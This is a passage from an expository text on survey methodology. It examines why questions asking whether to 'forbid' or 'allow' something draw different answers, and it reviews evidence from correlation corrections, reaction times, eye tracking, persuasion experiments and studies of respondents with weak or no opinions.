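Nobody can observe true scores, but Charles Spearman published a way to estimate their correlation in 1904:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of one question × reliability of the other)

Suppose people rate on seven-point scales how far they agree that the government should allow certain speeches, and how far they agree that it should forbid them. The researcher reverses the "forbid" scores by subtracting each from 8, so that a high number means tolerance on both questions. Otherwise the correlation between the two sets of scores would be negative. If the reliabilities are 0.80 for "forbid" and 0.70 for "allow", the highest correlation the researcher could expect, even if both questions measured exactly the same attitude, is the square root of 0.80 × 0.70, or about 0.75.

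If the observed correlation is 0.73, the corrected one is 0.73 / 0.748 ≈ 0.98, and the researcher can reasonably conclude that people drew on the same attitude both times. If the observed correlation is 0.45, the corrected one is 0.45 / 0.748 ≈ 0.60, which is too low for random error to explain. The two questions measure related but different attitudes, perhaps dislike of the speakers and distrust of the government.

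Schumacker quotes Jöreskog's rule that a corrected correlation "near unity" means the two tests measure the same trait. How near it must be depends on the sample. With 200 respondents, an observed correlation of 0.73 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.66 to 0.79, which becomes 0.88 to 1.05 after correction. The corrected interval includes 1, but also values low enough to suggest a modest difference between the attitudes.

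Even this range is too narrow, because it treats the two reliabilities as exactly known. *Inference for Disattenuated Correlations* (2026) identifies the same weakness in the standard interval for corrected correlations from published studies. If the reliabilities in the example were 0.85 and 0.80, the corrected correlation would be 0.89 instead of 0.98. If they were 0.70 and 0.60, it would be 1.13, which is impossible for a true correlation. Schumacker takes values above 1 as a sign that the errors are not random, and advises reporting them as 1. But such values can also arise by chance, as the interval for 200 respondents shows.

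Borrowing a reliability estimate from another survey is risky too. In *The Reliability of Survey Attitude Measurement*, Alwin and Krosnick found that older people and people with less schooling gave the least reliable reports of their attitudes. They also found that numbered scales were more reliable when more of the points were labelled in words, although they could not fully separate the effect of a question's format from that of its topic.

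Schumacker cites a warning that corrected correlations are not suited to testing hypotheses. Researchers can instead fit two statistical models to the answers, one that fixes the correlation between the true scores at 1 and one that lets it take the value that fits best. SAS's *Alternative Equation Formats* sets out this approach in symbols. If the second model improves the fit by no more than chance would, the data give no reason to think the two wordings measure different attitudes.

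Two yes/no questions can correlate weakly even when they measure the same attitude. In Rugg's experiment, 25% gave the tolerant answer to the "allow" question and 46% to the "forbid" question. Suppose everyone who would have allowed the speeches would also have declined to forbid them, and the answers contained no random error. The two questions would then rank people as consistently as yes/no answers permit, but the ordinary correlation could not exceed 0.63. Correcting for reliability would not help, since both reliabilities would be 1. A researcher who overlooked this could mistake a difference in how many people give the tolerant answer for a difference in the attitude being measured. Rating scales with several points reduce the problem, and special correlations for yes/no answers estimate how the underlying attitudes are related.

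### Getting two answers from each person

Correlating answers to the "forbid" and "allow" questions requires asking each person both, which Rugg did not do. Estimating reliability requires further answers, for example to the same question asked again.

People who are asked both questions may remember their first answer and repeat it to look consistent, or they may notice the two verbs and start thinking about the contrast. In either case, their second answer is not what they would have given to that question alone. Randomising the order of the questions balances these effects between the wordings but does not remove them, whereas asking each random half of the sample only one question avoids them.

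Memory can inflate the corrected correlation considerably. Suppose two questions each have a reliability of 0.70 and measure different attitudes whose true correlation is 0.80. With independent errors, the observed correlation would be 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.56, and the correction would recover 0.80. Now suppose people partly repeat their first answers, including the random error in them, so that the errors have a correlation of 0.5. Error makes up 30% of the variation in each question, so this adds 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.15 to the observed correlation, which becomes 0.71. Dividing by 0.70 gives 1.01, which would wrongly suggest that the two questions measure the same attitude.

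Curley and Wetcher-Hendricks point out in *Correction for Attenuation of the Multiple Correlation Coefficient Given Non-Independent Error Scores* that the standard corrections for correlations with several variables do not account for such shared errors. In the example, measuring reliability under the same conditions would help. If people also partly remember their answers when asked an identical question twice, the apparent reliability rises from 0.70 to 0.85, and the corrected correlation falls to 0.84, close to the true value.

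People probably find it easier to recognise a question they have just answered than one with a different verb. If memory affects only the identical questions, it raises their apparent reliability and makes the corrected correlation too low. For example, two wordings that measure exactly the same attitude could have an observed correlation of 0.70 and an apparent reliability of 0.85, which gives a corrected correlation of 0.82 instead of 1. Waiting a few weeks between the questions weakens the memory, but it also gives people time to change their minds.

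### Holleman's two correlational studies

Holleman applied this approach to "forbid" and "allow" in 1999. Her first experiment measured attitudes to environmental issues, and she repeated it with attitudes to ethnic groups. In both, she found that the forbid and allow questions were congeneric.

Kamoen and colleagues report that Holleman compared three correlations, each corrected for random error: between "forbid" and "allow" questions, between two identical "forbid" questions, and between two identical "allow" questions. All three were the same, so answers to questions with different verbs were as strongly correlated as answers to the same question asked twice.

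It is better to compare the corrected correlation between "forbid" and "allow" answers with the one for identical questions than with 1. If people change their minds between the two answers, even identical questions will have a corrected correlation below 1, and a researcher who looked only at "forbid" and "allow" might blame the verbs. The comparison also gives some protection against memory effects, provided they are about as strong when the verb changes as when it stays the same.

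The result makes it hard to argue that "forbid" questions measure, say, concern for civil liberties while "allow" questions measure approval of the activity. These attitudes overlap, but some people care a great deal about liberty and still disapprove of the activity. If the wordings measured different attitudes, those people would have lowered the correlation between them. However, the test covered only two topics. Kamoen and colleagues count 52 questions in Holleman's meta-analysis, and the size of the asymmetry varied enormously among them. Both sets of questions passed the test, but a pair with an unusually large gap might fail it.

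Congeneric questions measure the same attitude, but some can measure it less reliably than others. According to *The Meanings of ‘Yes’ and ‘No’*, "allow" questions are less homogeneous measures of the attitude than "forbid" questions because their answer options are vaguer, which is why "allow" has the lower reliability in the invented example.

### Relations with other variables

If two wordings are congeneric, they should also have similar relations with other variables. Suppose the true correlation between tolerance and years of schooling is 0.50. With the reliabilities from the example, and schooling measured without error, the observed correlation would be 0.50 × √0.80 ≈ 0.45 for "forbid" and 0.50 × √0.70 ≈ 0.42 for "allow". A researcher would reach much the same conclusion about schooling with either verb, even though the totals might be 20 points apart.

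Schuman and Presser's assumption of form-resistant correlation predicts that both wordings will have the same correlation with schooling. An ordinary split ballot can test this, because both halves of the sample also report their schooling. The test is weaker than Holleman's, because two quite different attitudes, such as tolerance and trust in the courts, could each have a correlation of 0.4 with schooling.

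Schuman and Presser (1977), in *Question Wording as an Independent Variable in Survey Analysis*, ran such tests on national samples of Americans, with questions on subjects including the causes of crime and the role of women in politics. They thought wording research had died out after the 1940s partly because it had looked almost exclusively at the totals for single questions. For each change of form, they checked whether the answers still had the same relation to education.

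The assumption held up fairly well for changes in how fully a question stated both sides and for the addition of a middle option. It failed when agree/disagree statements were compared with a choice between alternatives, when open questions were compared with closed ones, and for some changes in the tone of a word. Adding a "no opinion" option fell in between. Some changes that left the relation with education intact still shifted the totals considerably, since a middle option can attract a large share of respondents.

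People's habit of agreeing with statements can keep two wordings from measuring the same attitude. Suppose half of people at every level of education blame individuals more than social conditions for crime, and the other half blame social conditions more. Among those who hold the opposite view to the statement they hear, 30% of people with little schooling agree anyway, compared with 10% of graduates. When the statement blames individuals, 65% of people with little schooling and 55% of graduates agree, so the less educated seem harsher. When the statement blames social conditions, the percentages are the same, but the less educated seem more lenient. Two researchers using different wordings could publish opposite findings about education and attitudes to crime, even though the two groups hold the same views.

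Researchers often try to remedy a poor question by combining it with several others into an index, so that random errors cancel out. Schuman and Presser present evidence that this does not adequately solve the wording problem. In the invented crime example, if every statement in the index blames individuals, people who agree out of habit will do so repeatedly, and adding more statements will only make the false difference more consistent.

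The evidence on changes over time is more reassuring. *Replication of Two GSS Question Form Effect Experiments* (1988) covers two split ballots that the General Social Survey ran in 1974 and repeated in 1982. One added a "don't know" option to a question about how the courts treat criminals, and the other turned an agree/disagree statement about women in politics into a balanced choice. The wording effects generally recurred in 1982, and their size did not depend on the year, so either form would have shown roughly the same trend. But agree/disagree statements were among the forms that failed the comparison by education, so a wording that is safe for comparing years may still be unsafe for comparing social groups.

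The answer format can determine how answers correlate. *A Test of the Form-Resistant Correlation Hypothesis* examines surveys about the qualities parents value in children, where earlier research suggested that ratings and rankings led to different correlations. If the only qualities are honesty and obedience, a parent who rates both highly contributes to a positive correlation between them. But if parents must rank the two, putting one first puts the other second, so the correlation is −1 whatever they believe. With longer lists the effect is weaker, but ranking one quality higher still pushes others lower.

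Sampling error also matters when a study reports that a correlation "held" under both wordings. With 1,000 people in each half, the difference between two small correlations has a 95% margin of error of about 0.09. An experiment of that size could easily miss the difference between a correlation of 0.20 under one wording and 0.25 under the other. A difference that small is harmless for most purposes, but failing to detect it is not evidence that the two questions are congeneric.

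### When everyone shifts by the same amount

People might rate twenty bowls of soup, first on whether each is warm and then on whether it is hot. The "hot" ratings would be lower because the word implies a higher temperature, but the order of the bowls would stay the same. After correction for random error, the correlation between the two sets of ratings could be 1 even though the two words mean different things.

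"Forbid" and "allow" could differ in the same way. If "allow" suggests approval equally strongly to everyone, each person will need a little more tolerance before agreeing with it. In Jöreskog's equations, this changes only *a₁*, the constant for "allow", and a constant doesn't affect a correlation. Holleman's results are therefore compatible with a real difference in meaning, as long as it shifts everyone about equally.

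A high correlation can also hide differences in how people interpret a question. Suppose half the respondents take "allow" to mean "leave alone" and the rest take it to mean "give official permission", and that the stricter reading lowers a person's score by half a standard deviation of tolerance. If each person's reading is consistent and unrelated to their tolerance, the corrected correlation with "forbid" is still 0.97. With a shift of a full standard deviation, it is 0.89. A study with a few hundred respondents would probably miss the smaller shift, although the question is plainly ambiguous.

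If instead the same person reads "allow" one way today and the other way next week, the test will not detect the ambiguity. *Optimizing Brief Assessments in Research on the Psychology of Aging* lists ambiguity among the sources of random error in self-reports, and the correction removes random error. For the same reason, the test will not detect answers that people make up on the spot.

A low corrected correlation would not identify the cause either. After reverse-scoring, a stable habit of agreeing raises a person's tolerance score on "allow" and lowers it on "forbid". If this habit had only a tenth of the variance of tolerance, the corrected correlation would drop to 0.9 / 1.1 ≈ 0.82, even though both questions measured the same tolerance. Since Holleman found no drop, people in her studies probably differed little in this habit.

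Holleman took her correlations as support for the response-mapping explanation. Kamoen and colleagues object that this evidence is indirect and relies on separating the mental steps in advance. The correlations rule out some differences in the attitude people express, and Holleman inferred by elimination that mapping explains the remaining gap, without observing people as they answered.

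## Where in the answering process forbid and allow diverge

If Holleman's inference is right, Rugg's two groups formed much the same judgements about speeches against democracy and diverged only when they had to say yes or no. On the opposing view, the groups answered different questions, because forbidding something requires a government to pass and enforce a law, while not allowing it may only require withholding permission. The 21-point gap would then reflect a real difference between two policies.

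A legislator deciding whether to propose a ban would use Rugg's figures differently under each view. If the verbs differ in meaning, she should look at the 54% who would forbid the speeches and ignore the "allow" question, which measures a different opinion. If respondents make the same judgement under both wordings and only convert it into an answer differently, she can use either question to see which groups of voters are more tolerant. Neither percentage would be the true share of intolerant people, because each depends on where respondents draw the line between yes and no.

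To test the two views, researchers have reduced the four steps of the answering process to two stages. In Kamoen and colleagues' version, people understand the question, retrieve beliefs and form a judgement in the first stage, then fit that judgement to the answer options in the second. If the verbs differ in meaning, their effects should begin in the first stage.

### Reasons to think the verbs differ in meaning

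Schuman and Presser treated the forbid/allow experiment as a matter of tone, suggesting that "forbid" sounds harsher and so is harder to endorse, while "allow" may seem to encourage the behaviour. Tone could affect either people's judgement or only the answer they give. A harsh word might change their judgement by making them think of police and prisons, or it might only make them reluctant to say yes, whatever they have already concluded.

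For a more precise account of the difference, Holleman's *The Meanings of 'Yes' and 'No'* cites the linguist Leonard Talmy's 1988 analysis of verbs by the forces they imply. In this analysis, one party tends to act or to stay at rest, and another may oppose it. "Prevent" describes an opponent strong enough to block the tendency. "Let" describes an opponent that does not block it, either because it has withdrawn, as when someone pulls a plug and lets the water out, or because it never stepped in.

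In Rugg's question, the speakers tend to act and the government may oppose them. "Forbid" describes a government that blocks them. "Allow" can describe a government that lifts a restriction or one that never imposed any. A respondent may be happy for the government to stay out of the matter but dislike it lifting a restriction, because that seems to favour the speakers. The two verbs are strict opposites only if everything is either allowed or forbidden, but parents who have never been asked about midnight swimming, for example, have neither allowed nor forbidden it.

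*The Psychology of Framing* (Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues, 2024), a review of research on how wording influences people, argues more generally that framing effects are a sensible response to messages that communicate different information. It draws partly on frame semantics, a theory in which people understand a word through the general knowledge it brings to mind. "Bride", for example, makes sense only to someone who knows about marriage. In the same way, "forbid" may bring to mind rules and penalties, and "allow" requests and permission.

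Wording can also hint at the current situation. A question about forbidding speeches suggests that they are currently allowed, while a question about allowing them suggests that they are currently banned. Someone who accepts what each question suggests and prefers to leave things as they are will say no to both.

*Forbid/Allow Asymmetry in Persuasion* provides direct evidence that the verbs have different associations. In the last of its three experiments, Polish participants each rated one of the two words on scales from −5 to 5. On scales about blocking or continuing an action, "forbid" averaged −3.24 and "allow" 2.52. On scales contrasting caution, danger and loss with confidence, safety and gain, the averages were −2.65 and 1.75.

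None of this shows that the associations cause the gap in survey answers. A person can find "forbid" unpleasant and still reach the same view of the speeches. The argument that the two verbs convey different information is also too flexible to settle the matter. Almost any two wordings differ in some association, so a critic could find a sensible reason for nearly any gap, including the reversed gaps in some replications. Any difference in meaning must also be consistent with Holleman's finding that questions with either verb ranked people on the same underlying attitude.

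### What "yes" and "no" mean after each verb

Holleman's ten experiments of 2006 tested the leading mapping hypothesis, that moderate respondents avoid a yes to either verb as too extreme.

A simple model shows the gap this hypothesis has to explain. Suppose tolerance of the speeches is normally distributed and each question has a cut-off at which people switch between yes and no. The 25% of Rugg's respondents who said yes to "allow" would be above a cut-off 0.67 standard deviations over the mean. The 54% who said yes to "forbid" would be below a cut-off 0.10 standard deviations over the mean. The 21% of people between the cut-offs would say no whichever question they were asked. If "no, don't forbid" meant exactly the same as "yes, allow", the two cut-offs would coincide.

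Extreme connotations explained only part of the asymmetry, so Holleman added the vagueness of answers to "allow". In the model, this vagueness means that people have different cut-offs for "allow", so two equally tolerant people may give different answers. This fits her conclusion that "allow" is the less homogeneous measure. It's less obvious that vagueness would widen the gap. If individual cut-offs varied around 0.67 with a standard deviation of 1, the share saying yes to "allow" would rise from 25% to 32%, and Rugg's gap would shrink to 14 points. In the 1970s figures, where a small majority would have allowed the speeches, the same vagueness would lower the share by only about a point.

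Vagueness can therefore add much to the asymmetry only if it makes people lean towards answering no. That is plausible, since people have a reason to avoid saying yes when they are unsure what it would commit them to. But this explanation requires a further assumption about how people deal with doubt.

### Timing the answers

Reaction times can also separate the stages. In *Answering attitudinal questions*, Chessa and Holleman (2007) asked respondents about medical and ethical issues, using questions about either whether something should be forbidden or whether the government should allow it. According to Kamoen and colleagues, respondents read the question, pressed a button when they had finished, and then saw the answer options. They took equally long to read the "forbid" and "allow" questions, but took longer to answer the "forbid" questions once the options appeared.

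Chessa and Holleman built a mathematical model of how people store attitudes in memory and produce an answer. It uses point process theory, the mathematics of events that occur at random times, such as calls reaching a switchboard. They estimated the model's parameters from the "allow" data, then tested how well different versions of the model predicted the "forbid" data. The resulting model had a higher response threshold for "forbid", meaning that people needed more before they would commit to an answer.

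A much simpler model than theirs shows how one threshold can affect both speed and choice. Suppose beliefs for and against a ban come to mind one at a time, at random and equally often, and a person answers as soon as two point the same way. She says yes half the time, after an average of 2.5 beliefs. If she instead needs three beliefs in favour to say yes to "forbid", but still only two against to say no, the chance of a yes drops to 31% and the average number of beliefs rises to 3.1. If "allow" keeps the threshold of two for both answers, 50% say yes to "allow" and 69% say no to "forbid". Raising one threshold alone produces this 19-point gap and the slower answers to "forbid".

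Chessa and Holleman's model predicts both the answers to "forbid" questions and their timing using parameters taken from the "allow" data, which counts in its favour. The test is not completely independent, because they also used the "forbid" data to compare versions of the model. Predicting a new set of "forbid" answers would be stronger evidence.

Kamoen and colleagues object that the procedure was unnatural. People normally look back and forth between a question and its options, so separating the two may have distorted the process the times were supposed to measure.

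It's also unclear whether a raised threshold operates only during response mapping. According to *Forbid/Allow Asymmetry in Persuasion*, Chessa and Holleman suggested that people about to support a ban may retrieve extra arguments to be sure of their position or to defend it to someone else. If so, they are still retrieving beliefs after seeing the options, and those beliefs could change their judgement. Reaction times can show when the delay happens, but not what people are thinking during it.

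### Tracking where people look

In 2008, Kamoen and colleagues gave 56 people, mostly female university students, a web survey of 90 questions about Dutch smoking policy, and recorded the eye movements of 28 of them as they read normally. Sixty questions had a positive and a negative version, using pairs such as "good" and "bad" or "just" and "unjust" as well as "forbid" and "allow". Each person got a mixture of positive and negative versions.

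The design separated forming a judgement from mapping it onto an answer option as far as a normal screen allows. The type of answer scale varied from question to question, so respondents could not know the options until they looked at them. The options were also too far from the question to be visible while people read it. The time spent on the question before the first glance at the options therefore reflected understanding, retrieval and judgement, but not mapping.

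Kamoen and colleagues analysed four groups of questions. In the table, a favourable answer means agreement with a positive wording or disagreement with a negative one.

| Questions about | Favourable answers, positive wording | Favourable answers, negative wording | Question reread, positive wording | Question reread, negative wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New smoking policies (yes/no) | 78% | 82% | 39% | 52% |
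| Other measures against smoking (yes/no) | 61% | 73% | 41% | 66% |
| The role of politics (average, 1 to 5) | 3.69 | 3.89 | 51% | 53% |
| Protecting vulnerable people from smoke (average, 1 to 5) | 2.91 | 2.88 | 44% | 54% |

(For the 66%, the article's text has 61%, but the estimate from its statistical model converts to 66%.)

The usual wording effect appeared in the first three groups. First-reading times did not differ significantly between positive and negative questions in any group, and neither did rereading times when people reread. But people went back to negative questions significantly more often in every group except the one about politics. Kamoen and colleagues concluded that people understood the negative questions just as easily, but more often had trouble fitting their opinion to the answer options.

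The equal reading times are weaker evidence than they seem. Judging by the reported spread of times, a group of 14 questions answered by 28 people could reliably detect only differences in first reading of about 15% (0.3 seconds) or more, so a brief hesitation over one word would go unnoticed. In the group of questions about politics, people who later reread had first spent an average of 1.9 seconds on positive questions and 2.3 seconds on negative ones, but this difference was not statistically significant. Kamoen and colleagues acknowledge that they timed the whole question and could have missed an effect on the critical word.

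People could read "forbid" and "allow" equally fast and still understand them differently. The study tested the mapping explanation against an older theory that negative words are inherently harder to process, which predicts that people read them more slowly. The view that the two verbs describe different policies does not predict slower reading, so equal reading times would not rule it out.

The link between rereading and the wording effect is also inconsistent. Both appeared in the two groups of yes/no questions. With five-point scales, one group had a wording effect but no significant difference in rereading, while another had a difference in rereading but no wording effect. Kamoen and colleagues suggest that some questions about politics were so general that people reread them whichever way they were worded. This may be right, but they proposed it after seeing the results. If rereading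 is a sign of difficulty in mapping, that difficulty does not always change the answers.

### A delay at the negative word

*Why are negative questions difficult to answer?* (Kamoen, Holleman and colleagues, 2017) found the small effect that the earlier study could have missed. When people first read a question, they spent more time on a negative word such as "bad" than on its positive counterpart. Larger differences appeared later, when people reread negative questions longer and more often, especially when they answered no.

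These results rule out the strictest version of the mapping account, in which the wording has no effect until people turn to the answer options. They are weaker evidence against the claim that people form the same judgement under both wordings. A negative word may take longer to read because it is less common, has an extra syllable, or requires the reader to work out what it negates. These differences need not affect what people think of the policy. The 2017 study shows an early difference in effort, but showing an early difference in judgement would require separate evidence.

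The paper still places the main cause in the answers. It proposes that "no" to a negative question has a weakened meaning, just as calling a book "not bad" usually says less than calling it good. This would explain why people find "no" harder to process yet choose it more readily. Working out the weaker meaning takes effort, which would account for the rereading, but a weaker "no" also commits people to less.

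In Rugg's question, "no, don't forbid them" would be a mild answer that suits many people who do not want to endorse the speeches. This fits the raised threshold in Chessa and Holleman's model, since a mild "no" is easier to give than a "yes" to a ban. The main difficulty is that reading times don't show which meaning a person had in mind, so the weakened meaning is an interpretation of the pattern, though a natural one.

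### When people weigh arguments under each verb

*Forbid/Allow Asymmetry in Persuasion* provides the strongest evidence that the verb can affect the first stage, from three persuasion experiments with 655 participants in total. Participants gave their attitude to forbidding or allowing something, read arguments, and answered the same question again. In the first experiment, supporters of barbecuing in public parks read only arguments against it. In the other two, supporters and opponents read arguments on both sides. The second experiment's arguments were about either genetically modified (GM) crops or euthanasia, and the third's were only about GM crops. The table shows how far average attitudes moved towards the opposite side, on a scale from −5 to 5.

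| Experiment and group | Movement under "forbid" | Movement under "allow" |
|---|---|---|
| 1, supporters | 1.53 | 0.62 |
| 2, supporters | 1.06 | 0.31 |
| 2, opponents | 1.17 | 0.36 |
| 3, supporters | 1.63 | 0.72 |
| 3, opponents | 2.17 | 0.97 |

In every group, people moved more than twice as far under "forbid" as under "allow". Supporters and opponents of GM crops moved towards each other. If "forbid" simply drew attention to the negative arguments, both sides should have become more hostile to the crops.

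The researchers found signs that people also handled the arguments differently. In the third experiment, people rated arguments for their own side 1.62 points more persuasive than opposing arguments under "allow", but only 0.99 points more persuasive under "forbid". In the second, the thoughts people listed were less one-sided under "forbid". The researchers suggest that "forbid" makes people cautious, so they rely less on what they already believed.

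If so, the verb can change how people form a judgement, contrary to a pure mapping account. But poll respondents don't usually read six arguments before answering. The experiments show what the verb can do when people have new material to think about, and may reveal little about a respondent who answers in three seconds.

The researchers may also have misclassified some participants. They identified supporters and opponents by their answers to the initial question, which used "forbid" for some and "allow" for others. Someone opposed to GM crops who misread the "forbid" question might answer "strongly against" and be counted as a strong supporter. Her thoughts would then look unusually balanced or critical for a supporter, and if she read the final question correctly, she would also seem to have changed her mind.

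Such misreadings could produce much of the reported pattern. If one in ten people in the "forbid" group of the third experiment misread only the initial question, that would add about 0.6 points to the average movement. The difference between the verbs was 0.9 points for supporters and 1.2 for opponents. In the second experiment, supporters who got "forbid" listed more thoughts against their side than for it, as misclassification would produce. The researchers excluded eleven people in that experiment whose answers had moved the full width of the scale, and report that this made no substantial difference. That exclusion would not remove people who misread the question but chose less extreme answers.

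People's initial attitudes, measured before they saw any arguments, only weakly support the mapping view. "Forbid" produced more favourable attitudes than "allow" in only one of five comparisons, but each comparison was between people already on the same side. Rugg's gap is a difference in how many people take each side, so averages within the sides could easily miss it.

Even if the persuasion effect is real, it is unlikely to explain Rugg's gap, because it moves people away from their initial view, whichever view that is. In 1941, most people were against the speeches, so more balanced thinking under "forbid" could have reduced support for a ban. By the 1970s, most people were tolerant, so the same effect should have increased support for a ban. Yet Schuman and Presser found about the same gap in the same direction.

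### Why meaning and artefact overlap

Response mapping is the better-supported explanation for most of the gap in ordinary surveys. It fits the correlations between "forbid" and "allow" answers, the slower answers to "forbid" once the options appear, and the extra rereading of negative questions. Each kind of evidence has a weakness, but the weaknesses differ. For instance, a shift in meaning that affects everyone equally may not show up in correlations, and reaction times may not reveal a difference in content that doesn't slow the answer.

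The evidence is less independent than the variety of methods suggests, because Holleman wrote or co-wrote all five studies, from the correlations of 1999 to the eye tracking of 2017. None of the methods rules out that some respondents thought about a different policy when they heard the other verb. Hippler and Schwarz's explanation, that indifferent people say no to both questions, could also explain part of the gap.

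The gap reflects a real difference in what the answers mean, so it is not merely an artefact of the measurement method. According to the studies that favour mapping, "yes" and "no" take part of their meaning from the verb in the question. "No" after "forbid" therefore means something different from "yes" after "allow", and a person who says no to both verbs may have understood each question perfectly and given two accurate answers. The two answers commit her to different things, though her opinion of the speeches can be the same under both wordings.

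## Respondents with weak opinions or none

The response-mapping explanation assumes that people have an opinion of the speeches before they choose between yes and no. Pollsters have long suspected that many people have none, and that wording mainly affects their answers. Stanley Payne wrote in 1951 that the wording of a question should not greatly change the stand of people with strong convictions. Hadley Cantril had made a similar claim in 1944. Krosnick and Schuman (1988), in *Attitude Intensity, Importance, and Certainty and Susceptibility to Response Effects*, quote both men and note that almost everyone accepted the idea but hardly anyone had tested it. They found only three earlier tests, and the results were inconsistent.

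### Indifferent people who say no twice

*Not forbidding isn't allowing* contains the best-known version of the idea for "forbid" and "allow", which is that indifferent people endorse neither verb and so say no to both questions. If 40% of a population want the speeches allowed, 40% want them banned and 20% don't care, then 60% will say no when asked whether the government should allow the speeches, but only 40% will say yes when asked whether it should forbid them. Measured opposition is 20 points higher with "allow", and that gap equals the share of indifferent people.

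The explanation fits the fact that the gap varies greatly in size, since some topics leave more people indifferent than others. It does not fit the experiments in which the gap was reversed, because a reversal requires more people to say yes to both questions than no to both.

Indifferent people must lean towards no to produce the gap. If the indifferent 20% tossed a coin, half of the population would say yes to each question and the two wordings would match. The proposed reason for the lean is that only saying yes means endorsing something.

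The supporting data include a mail survey of a random sample of 720 people in a West German industrial city, of whom 87% replied. Holleman and colleagues appear to cite this work for the finding that the asymmetry disappears once researchers exclude people who say they are indifferent. Waterplas and colleagues, who interviewed Flemish housewives, also concluded that indifferent people caused the asymmetry. But they had only about 150 women per wording, so their estimate of any gap would have a margin of error of about 11 points, and more after excluding the indifferent.

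The exclusions suggest that the gap comes from people who are not firmly on either side, but they don't show that those people lack opinions. "Indifferent" could describe someone who has never thought about the speeches, or someone who has thought about them and ended up in the middle. The second person has an opinion, and the hypothesis tested in *The Meanings of 'Yes' and 'No'* explains why she would avoid an extreme-sounding yes. Excluding both kinds of people would remove the gap whichever kind caused it. Krosnick and Schuman read the German paper as being about how extreme the answers sound.

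### Opinions assembled on the spot

In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse made the classic argument that many survey answers don't reflect real opinions. He used interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Many people changed sides between interviews. On one question, about leaving electric power and housing to private business, answers four years apart agreed about as well as answers two years apart. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the answers four years apart would have agreed less. Converse concluded that a minority had firm opinions and the rest answered as if at random. By his interpretation, as many as 80% of people had no real position on some questions.

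If 20% of people never change their answer and the other 80% toss a coin each time, 60% of people will give the same answer in any two interviews, however far apart the interviews are. But the political scientist Christopher Achen objected in 1975 that vague questions could produce the same instability among people with real views. Coin-tossing also does not explain why one wording gets more support than another.

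John Zaller and Stanley Feldman proposed in 1992 that most people hold a mixture of considerations, meaning reasons for and against a policy, and answer according to whichever ones are on their mind at the time. If so, wording can change an answer by changing which considerations come to mind. Their account resembles the retrieval step of the answering process that Tourangeau and Rasinski described in *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement* (1988).

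Suppose two people each think of three considerations at random and answer with the majority. If 60% of the first person's considerations favour allowing the speeches, she will support them 65% of the time. If 95% of the second person's do, she will support them 99% of the time. Now suppose one wording makes each opposing consideration twice as likely to come to mind as each favourable one. The first person's chance of supporting the speeches falls to 39%, but the second person's falls only to 97%.

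The first person in this example may know a great deal about free speech and care about it deeply, but her answer is unstable because her reasons conflict. If Zaller and Feldman are right, asking people how much they care about an issue is a poor way to identify those whose answers will change with the wording.

### What happens when people can say they don't know

Some survey answers don't come from an opinion that people held before the interview. Many people gave views on the obscure bills in Schuman and Presser's experiments, and Kalton and Schuman report that George Bishop and his colleagues got similar results with a fictional issue. People cannot recall an opinion about an issue that does not exist, though they may guess from the question what it is about and react to that.

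Researchers try to use filters to screen out answers from people with weak opinions or none. A quasi-filter adds "no opinion" to the answer options, while a full filter first asks "Do you have an opinion on this?" In Schuman and Presser's experiments, full filters typically raised the share of "don't know" answers by 20 to 25 points. Bishop and his colleagues usually found increases of the same size, but the increase was much smaller on a very familiar topic and much larger on an unfamiliar one.

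If the people who say they have no opinion when a question offers that option would otherwise have guessed, adding this filter should change the split among the remaining answers. Suppose three-quarters of people have real opinions, split 70 to 30, and the rest answer at random. The split will be 65 to 35 without the filter and 70 to 30 with it. In most of Schuman and Presser's experiments, however, the split among people who gave an opinion did not differ significantly between the two forms, though a single experiment of ordinary size could easily miss a difference of 5 points. Guessing should also weaken the relation between one opinion and another, so a filter should strengthen it. Kalton and Schuman mention one case in which the relation became stronger and another in which it became weaker.

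A filter may also discourage people who have an opinion from giving it. In *"No opinion"-filters*, Hippler and Schwarz (1988) gave 320 American students a controversial statement about Russia and asked what they expected next. Students who saw no filter expected an average of 1.9 follow-up questions, while those who saw the filter "Have you thought enough about this issue to have an opinion on it?" expected 7.4. The students who saw the filter also expected harder questions and were less confident that they would know enough to answer.

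In a telephone survey of 336 adults in Mannheim, Hippler and Schwarz asked whether horror videos harm teenagers. 25% said they had no opinion when the question had a strongly worded filter, 7% when the filter was weaker, and 3% when there was none. The interviewers still put the question to the people who had been filtered out, and all of them answered it.

Those answers do not look random. Only one of the 35 people who had claimed no opinion said the videos were "not at all harmful", whereas choosing blindly among the four options would have produced about nine. But only 29% of them called the videos "very harmful", compared with 56% of people who had said they had an opinion. So they may have had a mild general view that they did not think worth defending in a long interview.

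Hippler and Schwarz's next survey points to another possibility, that some people may borrow what they take to be the common view when an interviewer presses them. They asked 165 adults near Heidelberg for their opinion on the sale of leaded petrol and what they thought the majority believed. The 10% who first claimed no opinion again all gave one when pressed, and on a seven-point scale their average answer was almost the same as their average guess about the majority. People who had claimed an opinion placed themselves, on average, a full point away from the majority. Only 16 or 17 people had first claimed no opinion, so Hippler and Schwarz drew no firm conclusion.

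### Whether strong opinions resist wording

Krosnick and Schuman tested Payne's claim using 27 split-ballot experiments in telephone surveys of American adults between 1974 and 1984. After each experimental question, interviewers asked how strongly people felt about the issue, how certain they were or how important it was to their vote. If Payne was right, the wording effect should be smaller among people who felt strongly, were more certain or rated the issue as important. The table shows eight of the results, in percentage points.

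| Experiment | Measure of strength | Effect among people with stronger opinions | Effect among people with weaker opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Forbid" or "allow" speeches, December 1983 | Certainty | 17.0 | 18.9 |
| "Forbid" or "allow" speeches, April 1984 | Feeling | 21.7 | −0.1 |
| Order of options, oil supplies, late 1982 | Certainty | 8.9 | 18.3 |
| Agree/disagree or a choice, blame for crime, late 1982 | Feeling | 28.6 | 20.9 |
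| Order of two questions on abortion, August 1979 | Certainty | 10.1 | 28.1 |
| Order of two questions on abortion, July 1983 | Certainty | 25.0 | 22.0 |
| Middle option, marijuana penalties, February 1976 | Feeling | 9.5 | 23.2 |
| Middle option, marijuana penalties, August 1977 | Importance | 5.6 | 26.7 |

Some experiments had two measures of opinion strength, which gave 31 tests in total. The effect was larger among people with weaker opinions in 15 tests and among people with stronger opinions in the other 16. A meta-analysis of all the experiments also found no overall difference between the two groups.

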